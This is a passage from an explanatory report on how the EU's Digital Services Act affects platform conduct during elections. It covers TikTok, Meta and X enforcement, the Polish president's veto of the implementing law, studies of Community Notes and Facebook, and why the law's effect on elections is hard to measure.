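Luise Quaritsch of the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute, reviewed the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 for the DSA Observatory. She found that hidden networks were a concern in all three and that the platforms recognised the threat. TikTok said it had banned over 26,000 accounts in a single network in Romania. The platforms wrote less about three problems that observers kept reporting: political advertising, influencers who hide that they are paid, and recommender systems that give some candidates a far larger audience than others.

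The DSA does not oblige platforms to give candidates balanced reach, and the platforms' measures mainly concern manipulation such as fake engagement. But a recommender system can favour one candidate without any manipulation. Quaritsch points out that this problem may get worse now that Meta and Google no longer sell political advertisements in the EU, because a candidate who gets little reach from the algorithm can't buy advertisements there to make up for it.

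Monitors found much the same after her review. Platforms acted on half of the AI items that EDMO Ireland flagged in 2025, and in Hungary Fidesz's allies put removed advertisements back online within a day. In Poland, TikTok videos alleging fraud drew millions of views in 2025, and similar claims later spread on TikTok in Spain. These recurring failures suggest that the yearly assessments have not fixed the problems, but they do not show that nothing changed, because monitors see only what platforms failed to stop.

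Some signs suggest that the law changes platforms' conduct. Meta simplified its reporting tools after the Commission's preliminary findings, and TikTok's internal documents describe a worldwide change to its rules as mainly a response to the DSA. Neither change directly concerns AI in elections. Some conduct also moved the other way while the law was in force. For example, Google removed fact-checks from its search results.

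X is the clearest example of an uncooperative company. According to Quaritsch, it continued to reject researchers' requests for data on elections after it lost court cases and the Commission fined it. The action plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 may change this, but not before January. Quaritsch worries more broadly that the DSA relies on companies to assess themselves in good faith. American companies have less reason to do so while their government threatens trade retaliation over fines.

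### National authorities and the Polish veto

National capacity varies a great deal. In May 2025 the Commission took Spain, Poland, Czechia, Cyprus and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice for not giving their coordinators what they needed. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) reports a survey of 14 of the EU's 27 coordinators between 3 June and 15 July 2026. MedDMO, the fact-checking and research hub for Greece, Cyprus and Malta in the EDMO network, calls the survey exploratory. The coordinators were describing their own work, so their answers can reveal shortages of staff or money, but not whether any platform behaved differently as a result.

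In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill that would have implemented the DSA in Polish law. The bill would have let regulators order platforms to block certain illegal content and let people affected go to court. Nawrocki objected to letting officials who answer to the government decide what may appear online, and compared the idea to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*.

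His objection had some basis. An authority that can order posts removed within days, before a judge has reviewed them, deserves suspicion during an election, whichever party is in government. But the bill concerned illegal content, and the veto also delayed provisions unrelated to blocking, such as a coordinator with the power to handle complaints and supervise Polish platforms. Parliament could separate those provisions from the blocking powers. The veto does not affect the Commission's powers over TikTok or X in Poland.

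EU DisinfoLab's newsletter covered Poland's veto again in December 2026. Poland is due to hold a parliamentary election in 2027, and unless the law changes before then, Polish voters will be in the same position as Spanish voters were.

### Compliance, exposure and elections

Someone who says that the EU's rules protect elections is making three claims, and the evidence gets thinner with each.

The evidence on whether platforms comply comes from audits, monitoring reports and the Commission's cases. It points to partial compliance, with the largest gaps in labelling and access to data. Quaritsch notes that a first Commission decision on elections could supply the benchmarks that the DSA lacks. Until then, even companies that want to comply have to guess how much they must do.

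The evidence on whether compliance lowers exposure concerns single measures. A study of about 40,000 posts on X estimated the effect of a Community Note by comparing posts that got one with similar posts that did not. People reposted a post about 46% less after the note appeared, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only about 11%, because most of the sharing had already happened. The same limit applies to nearly every measure in the guidelines, since a label, removal or demotion that arrives on the second day can reduce only the exposure still to come.

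Removals also do little for exposure when, as with the Hungarian advertisements, the operators soon upload the same material again.

The best evidence on whether lower exposure protects elections comes from the United States, where researchers worked with Meta around the 2020 presidential election. In one experiment, they removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In another experiment, researchers paid thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. This had close to zero effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief in the election's legitimacy.

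The last result is directly relevant to Spain, where the main falsehood was about the election's legitimacy. It suggests that a few weeks with fewer fraud videos would not have changed many minds. However, the American users' friends and television channels carried on as before, so the experiments could not test what happens when a whole country sees less of something. They also measured average effects, and a small group can decide a close election. Both experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available.

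Whether the measures work probably depends on the kind of falsehood. If fewer voters see a fake notice that polling day has moved, fewer might stay at home because of it. The belief that elections are rigged builds up over years from many sources, so taking down ten videos in October will not undo it. The case for rules against false information about the voting process is therefore the strongest, even without a study to prove that they protect an election.

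### Why there is no comparison with an election without the rules

A proper test would compare an election under the DSA with the same election without it. No study has done this, and it would be very difficult because the strictest duties began for the first very large services in all member states at once, in August 2023. No EU country voted without those duties in 2024, so there is no comparison group.

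Countries outside the EU are a poor comparison group for measuring the DSA's effect. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found more viral AI cases in the 2024 British election than in the European and French elections combined. The DSA could explain the difference, but generators also handled English best, and British researchers are more likely to notice British fakes. Large platforms also tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. If TikTok changed its global rules because of the DSA, some of the effect would have reached British users too, and the comparison would understate it.

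Comparisons over time are no easier. Romania's two presidential elections, held within half a year, are a poor natural experiment because the DSA applied to both and other conditions changed. In the second election, the leading candidate from the first could not stand, TikTok was under investigation, and the vote drew wide attention across Europe. Generators also improve so quickly that a later election may have more fakes even if every platform handles them better.

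Researchers could make smaller comparisons. The marking duty now covers existing generators, so they could repeat Indicator's test with the same tools and platforms to see whether the labelling rate rises above 30%. They could also ask ChatGPT the same questions about voting before and after its duties begin in January.

Platforms could produce still better evidence, because they can assign measures at random. During the 2027 French presidential campaign, for example, TikTok could change the position of its AI label for one in ten users, or apply the label at a lower threshold of certainty for them, and measure what they watched and shared. The 2024 guidelines recommend such tests. Weakening protection for some voters would be hard to defend, so the test should compare the present measure with a stronger one. The results would cover single measures on one platform, not the law as a whole,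 but they would help the Commission learn which of its recommendations are worth insisting on.
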